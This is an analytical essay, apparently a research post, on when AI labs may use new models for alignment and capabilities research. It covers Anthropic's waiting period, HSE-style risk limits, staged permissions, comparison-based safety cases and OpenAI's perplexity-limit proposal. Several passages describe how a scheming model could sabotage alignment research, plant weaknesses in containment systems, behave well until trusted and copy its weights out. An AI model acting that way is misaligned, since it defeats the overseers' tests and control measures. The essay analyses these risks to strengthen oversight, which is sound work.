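The wait probably has little effect on Anthropic's pace today, even though METR found in November that help from AI nearly doubled it, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic can continue using its older models for capabilities research during the wait. Suppose these make progress 1.8 times as fast as people would alone, and the new model would raise this to 2. Working at 1.8 for 14 days loses

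14 × (2 − 1.8) / 2 = 1.4 days

of progress. A 90-day wait would lose nine days. The loss would be larger if the new model were a much bigger improvement.

METR's finding is a better argument for giving safety work some kind of advantage. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes alignment research only 1.5 times as fast, a capabilities project that would have taken people two years takes 12 months, while an alignment project of the same length takes 16. METR's figure is for how fast the models improve, though, so a company would need a separate estimate for alignment. Any such figure also depends on a guess about how fast people would have worked without AI.

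Under the exemption, a new model that passes its internal assessments could start on alignment research immediately, but would have to wait until the fifteenth day to work on its successor's capabilities. If it remains Anthropic's best model for four months, it could spend 120 days on safety and 106 on capabilities, which gives safety work about 13% more time. With a 90-day wait, safety work would get four times as much time as capabilities work. The head start only helps if Anthropic has enough people, computing power and good projects ready to use it.

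The reasoning behind the exemption fits a counterfactual standard because it depends on the research's purpose. Safety research can justify some action risk by lowering the risk from later systems, whereas capabilities research may raise that risk. An absolute standard would apply the same limit to both. Anthropic would have to show that the model was safe enough for each task, given what it could access and what damage it could do, and could not start using it earlier for alignment research on the grounds that the research has a good purpose.

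The strongest argument against the exemption is that a scheming model could do the most harm in safety work. If it sabotages capabilities research, the company gets a worse or later product, but sabotaging alignment research may weaken the tests and monitors that people will use on later systems, and perhaps on the model itself. The exemption would let the model start safety work when people have had the least time to study the model.

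The value of extra testing time depends on what people would learn from it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the new model is scheming, and a 20% chance that a scheming model doing alignment research would cause a catastrophe. The action risk from scheming is then 0.2%. If two more weeks of testing would catch half of all scheming models, waiting would cut this to about 0.1%. Starting immediately is better only if the extra two weeks of research would lower the other risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the other risk is 20%, the research would have to remove more than 1/200 of it. A model much better at alignment research than its predecessor might do that, but a small upgrade would not, because the older model could do nearly as much in those two weeks.

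Deciding which work counts as safety is also hard. As Leike warned in 2022, most day-to-day alignment research resembles other machine-learning research. For example, a better way of scoring an AI's answers during training could make the next model both more honest and better at its job. A company that wants to start early on such a project has a reason to call it safety work, and its staff may sincerely believe it is.

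Security work has a similar problem. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Claude is helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own more secure versions. This may well make Anthropic harder to attack. But if a new model did this work in its first two weeks and was scheming, it could leave weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it.

An exemption based on access would avoid some of these problems. A new model could immediately start fixing known failures in small open models, where a mistake does little harm. The lab would wait before letting it write security software or influence the next model's training. Alignment research would lose part of its head start, but mainly on the tasks where a scheming model would be most dangerous.

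### Delaying the next model

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei's main reason, which was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

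This reason fits an absolute bar, because Anthropic made the start of training depend on its own safety work, not on what its rivals do. To apply such a bar fully, Anthropic would also have to decide in advance what level of security and alignment is good enough. The word "satisfied" leaves that decision to the company's judgment in January, when it will be under pressure to start.

Under a counterfactual standard, the main question would be whether a less careful competitor might take the lead during the delay. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay is therefore a real sacrifice, but it may not change who leads, so it could easily pass this test too.

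Along with the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others to this work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. This is modest evidence against the worry that a company will keep its best people on capabilities as the danger grows. The evidence would be stronger if the staff stayed on safety work after training starts.

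Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Fixing that many issues made the delay useful, but the remaining risk is hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were or how many are left.

### Amodei's argument for continuing

Amodei has explained the wider reasoning behind these decisions in two essays. The first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came out in September and proposed three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

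In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives more of his reasons for building AI at all. He argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, because developers and governments can change it. He accepts that the risks can never be zero but thinks good choices can make them "very small". That sounds like an absolute standard, although he does not give a number.

He defends Anthropic itself by arguing that a company that builds AI carefully, publishes its safety methods and supports regulation can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Other companies then often become more interested in those practices.

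Amodei acknowledges that this strategy works better when Anthropic leads and that leading also speeds up the whole field. A fair estimate of Anthropic's effect on total risk has to include both. If its example cuts the risk from the industry from 20% to 18%, but the faster race adds three percentage points, total risk rises to 21%. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. His judgment is some evidence for the strategy, but it is difficult to check because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

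He considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. This promise resembles an absolute standard with the burden of proof reversed, since Anthropic would continue until it was convinced that safe AI was impossible, rather than stop until it could show that its own AI was safe.

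Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. He would like Amodei to make "a much better safety case". This is a fair criticism of the essay. Anthropic does argue in detail in its risk reports that its current models pose a low risk, but the reports cannot establish that people will be able to control much more capable ones. A promise to stop is also of little use if nobody has said what evidence would trigger it.

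Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence as well as racing to the top on safety, and that it encourages other companies to do both. He thinks even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, so the safety gains don't seem to him to justify the added racing. Amodei could reply that the other companies would race anyway. That would weaken the objection, but he would have to say how much Anthropic is speeding them up.

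Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant developer joined it. The answer would help to separate the absolute standard from the counterfactual one. If Amodei thinks such a pause would be good, his main reason for continuing is what other developers would do, and an enforceable agreement should change his mind. If he would still oppose a pause, he must be relying on the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely, and he would need to defend the risk without pointing to rivals.

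Amodei's proposed legislation would partly take the decision away from companies. Companies would have to assess the risks to alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. For alignment research, this would be a larger change than the 14-day wait, because a company could no longer approve the use based only on its own comparison with its rivals.

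Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the rules would have enough force. A company that wants to mislead regulators could write a risk report that follows the rules without being candid. He also reports that AI companies have not fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators would be best placed to tell a regulator whether a company's safety argument matches what happens inside it, but only for the work they are allowed to see.

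## Rules that combine an absolute limit with a comparison

A company can combine the two standards in a rule that requires a use of AI to lower the total risk of catastrophe and also forbids any use whose own risk is above a fixed ceiling. British safety regulators have long combined a limit with a comparison in a similar way for industries such as chemicals and nuclear power.

### How British regulators weigh risks

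The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions. In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity has to stop unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the bottom region, the risk is so small that HSE usually asks for nothing more. In the middle region, people tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

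HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives rough figures for the boundaries:

- A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 is the most that a worker should normally face.
- For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000.
- Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups.
- An accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

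HSE combines a limit with a comparison because each has a weakness on its own. Fixed limits can push regulators into planning for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk. The counterfactual standard also allows high risk when the baseline risk is high.

In the middle region, HSE requires an operator to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so an operator may have to pay for one that costs somewhat more than its benefit is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the "grossly disproportionate" test from a 1949 court ruling. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

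A research director following this rule would have to add a monitor or run more tests unless doing so took money, computing power or time far out of proportion to the benefit. This extra weight on safety makes sense when the company gives up its own money or computing power. But delay at an AI company can also raise the risk from rivals, which falls on everyone. She should give that risk the same weight as the risk from her own AI, because both are risks of catastrophe.

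### Why the figures do not carry over to AI

HSE's figures come from industries with long records of accidents. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, so even a dangerous industry was far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE acknowledges that its limits "rarely bite", and its inspectors usually check whether an operator follows recognized good practice. AI has no record of catastrophes to calculate a rate from, and developers do not agree on how to measure the danger.

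The number of people at risk is an even bigger problem. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk of death would equal the probability of the catastrophe, so HSE's limit for the public would allow a probability of 0.01% a year. But HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is one in 5,000 a year, or an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A catastrophe that killed eight billion people would stay within that average only if its probability were below about one in 800 billion a year. HSE did not design either limit for AI, and the probabilities they imply for a catastrophe differ by a factor of about 80 million.

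HSE's method for new technology is more useful than its figures. Where no good practice exists, HSE expects operators to follow the nearest existing practice as far as they can. It then presumes that they will reduce the risk further unless the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI company could follow this method without an agreed risk figure.

Someone still has to set the upper limit. The British framework began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, the inquiry's 1986 report recommended that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. The limit for accidents with many deaths was based on the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. AI companies have made a promise that resembles the framework's top region. Under the Seoul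 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Anterola and colleagues quote, each company is to set its own thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

### Three rules and four cases

The table applies three rules to four invented cases. In every case, the risk of catastrophe without the use, *r*, is 20%. The action risk is *a*, and *b* is the share of *r* that the research removes. Under the earlier formula, the counterfactual bar allows *a* to be up to about 2.4% when *b* is 10%, and allows no action risk when *b* is zero.

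| Case | *a* | *b* | Total risk with the use | Absolute bar of 0.1% | Counterfactual bar | Counterfactual bar with a 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.05% | 10% | 18.04% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Two | 0.5% | 10% | 18.41% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Three | 2% | 10% | 19.64% | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Four | 0.05% | 0% | 20.04% | Pass | Fail | Fail |

In case four, the absolute bar permits a use that adds risk without any benefit. The increase is only 0.04 percentage points, but twenty such uses would carry a combined action risk of about 1%.

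In case two, the absolute bar forbids a use that would lower the total risk by about 1.6 points. The ceiling forbids case three, but that use would lower the total by less than 0.4 points, and only if the company had judged *r* and *b* correctly. If the research removed 8% of the other risk instead of 10%, case three would fail the plain counterfactual bar as well. It seems reasonable to give up this small and doubtful gain in return for a limit that a company cannot raise by making gloomier forecasts about its rivals.

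A bar of 0.1% is not especially strict by HSE's standards. If each use lasts a year and a catastrophe would kill everyone, it matches HSE's limit for workers. Cases one and four would both fail the stricter limit for the public.

The verdicts are less certain than they appear in the table, because nobody can estimate *a* precisely. If *a* could be ten times higher or lower, seven of the twelve verdicts could change. Case two could pass or fail under every rule, since its action risk could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%. If case one's action risk is 0.5%, it still passes both versions of the counterfactual bar but fails the absolute bar. Case three fails the absolute bar even if its action risk is only 0.2%. Case four has no benefit, so it fails both counterfactual rules however small its risk, and the company does not need a precise estimate of *a* for such a use.

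Using the middle estimate would make the company too permissive. If the true risk is equally likely to be a tenth of that estimate, equal to it, or ten times it, the average risk is 3.7 times the estimate. In case two, the average is 1.85%, which meets the plain counterfactual bar but exceeds the 1% ceiling.

A stricter rule would compare the ceiling with the top of the plausible range. Case one would pass, and case two would fail until the company could show that its estimate was too low by at most a factor of two. This would give the company a reason to collect better evidence, but also a reason to claim that its range is narrow, so an outside reviewer should set the range.

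Because action risks add up, the ceiling also has to cover all of a company's research use over some period. Otherwise, a company could meet it by dividing one research program into ten projects. HSE similarly sets yearly limits. For accidents with many deaths, it assesses a site as a whole, including all the chemical units one company controls there.

### Permission in stages

A company could approve its AI for one kind of work at a time, starting with work whose results people can check. The table shows how this might work.

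| Work | Evidence needed before it starts | What should halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing known failures in small open models | The monitor catches cheating that testers have planted | Cheating gets into a reported result |
| Open-ended experiments in a sandbox | Experts find the errors in AI-written studies of questions they have already answered | Someone finds a serious error that reviewers missed |
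| Work on the next model's training | People who had no part in the training audit the results, using tests as long as the real projects | The next model behaves worse in use than in the audits |
| Arguments that a safety case depends on | People can reconstruct the argument without the AI's help | Reviewers accept an argument they cannot explain |

The company would estimate *a* and *b* separately for each kind of work. With *r* at 20%, the counterfactual bar is stricter than a 1% ceiling unless the research removes more than about 4% of the other risk. The counterfactual bar would therefore usually set the limit for early work on small models, which may do little to make powerful AI safe, and the ceiling would set it for more ambitious work. Early work may also be worth doing for what people learn about the AI, but the company should say in advance what it expects to learn.

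The evidence required should grow with the harm a mistake could do. By the earlier formula for clean test records, a monitor would have to catch all 300 planted cheats in a test to show that it probably misses less than 1% of cheats.

The tests also need to resemble the next kind of work. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so a model could pass every short test and still ignore a restriction days into a project. OpenAI turned failures it had observed into new tests, and found that improving its models' performance on them led to safer behavior in real use. A company could likewise turn failures from easier work into tests before giving the AI harder work.

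A scheming AI could game this system by behaving well until it was given work worth sabotaging. Good results on small models are therefore better evidence of the AI's skill, and of how well people check it, than of its goals. Before letting the AI influence the next model's training, the company needs evidence that does not depend on the AI's good behavior, such as tests of whether the company's safeguards would hold against an AI trying to defeat them.

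Staff could also game it by describing an open-ended project as a benchmarked one. Someone outside the project should classify the work and decide when the AI may move to the next stage. If the company never refuses a promotion, or shortens the tests whenever a rival releases a new model, the stages have probably become a formality. Serious failures with no warning signs in earlier tests would suggest that the tests are poor.

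### Safety cases written as comparisons

For much alignment research, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so people cannot simply count the AI's mistakes, but they may still be able to compare its work with something familiar. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes comparison among the kinds of argument a safety case can use. It notes that people often judge AI against human or automated systems that were never formally certified, so the argument becomes that the AI is "no worse than baseline".

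Their case study is an AI system for evaluating tenders, the bids that companies submit for government contracts. Comparing the system with officials makes sense here because officials already evaluate bids and there may be no single correct ranking. The same argument needs more support when a mistake could lead a company to trust a scheming AI than when it could cost the government money through a bad contract.

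For alignment research, the natural baseline is a team of human researchers. A company might claim that reviewers miss no more errors in AI-written papers than in human-written ones. To test this, it could plant one error in each of 100 AI-written papers and 100 human-written ones. If reviewers missed 12 errors in the AI-written papers and 10 in the others, the difference would be two percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of nearly plus or minus nine points. The true miss rate for AI-written papers could therefore be more than ten points higher. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 1,900 papers of each kind.

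The company and its reviewers would not have to forecast what rivals will do, which makes the comparison easier to check than a full counterfactual argument. But it also covers much less. Even if reviewers miss errors at the same rate, an AI that writes a hundred times as many papers will leave a hundred times as many undetected errors. Human researchers are also unlikely to copy a model's weights to an outside computer, so comparing the AI's research with theirs does not address that risk. A safety case could use the comparison to support its claims about the quality of the research, but it would still need an absolute argument about escape and sabotage.

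The easiest way to game a comparison is to choose a weak baseline, such as an overworked human team or the company's previous model. Comparing each model with the last also brings back the "boiling frog" problem. Keeping the same human baseline and a set of hidden test papers would prevent this. Lee and colleagues also propose a registry of verified safety cases, which would let overseers compare systems, trace changes, and see whether companies kept switching to easier baselines.

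A comparison is failing if new models keep passing it while people find more serious errors in research the company has already relied on. The company should therefore have people recheck a random sample of old papers, including ones nobody has complained about.

### Agreements that change the baseline

The designs so far take rivals' behavior as given, but an agreement between developers could lower *r* itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

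The limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. Pachocki gives its logarithm, which gets smaller as the predictions improve:

log-perplexity = −(average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and 0.69 to about 50%.

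On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results when OpenAI gave it open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He also thinks that, as soon as 2027, AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He thinks alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

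The proposal has the form of an absolute limit, but if a company accepted it, others would be holding back too. The proposal would also affect the counterfactual bar. If an agreement cut *r* from 20% to 5%, research that removed a tenth of the remaining risk would justify an action risk of only about 0.5%, down from 2.4%, and case three would clearly fail. If human researchers used the extra time to do half of what the AI would have contributed, the justified risk would fall to about 0.26%, and case two would fail as well.

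The agreement would not settle whether a particular AI may do alignment research. Developers would probably want to use models below the limit to help reach the milestone, and those models could already be dangerous, so developers would still need a ceiling on *a*.

No such agreement exists yet. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The day after the proposal, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed deal or public response from other labs.

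Critics pointed out that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models. He used each model's perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same holds elsewhere, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most.

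Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. The result could easily be too optimistic, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Halving the speed of AI development could still be valuable if alignment researchers used the time well, but the limit would not stop development at a known level of danger.

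Developers would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, a model that divides it into 1,250 tokens has a loss of 0.8 per token, while one that divides it into 1,600 has a loss of about 0.63. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and Ivanov's study did so. Differences in training data are harder to adjust for, since a model that has seen more code will predict code better.

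A developer could also make its model's perplexity look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. An auditor could look for such tricks by briefly retraining the model and checking whether its perplexity suddenly drops. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

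Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on that post, prefers caps on computing power or delays before deployment. Anthropic's waiting period resembles this approach. A cap on computing power is easy to define, but developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount, so a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than computing power alone. A combination of limits would be harder to get around than any one of them.

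Anterola and colleagues argue that companies need both a common minimum and a common way of measuring it. Outsiders could start comparing and auditing companies on that basis now, but enforcement would need an oversight body with real powers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that Pachocki, in an earlier essay from September, also wanted shared requirements that auditors, governments or international organizations would back. Outside enforcement would also help with the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer could not decide alone that the milestone had arrived.

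Somebody would still have to judge whether the milestone had been met. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Developers could reduce the temptation to declare success by choosing the test before they reach the limit. For example, they could require a new monitor to catch sabotage by models that another team had trained to evade it. The agreement would not be working if developers rewrote that test after a model failed it, or if serious incidents kept increasing while every developer stayed within the limit.
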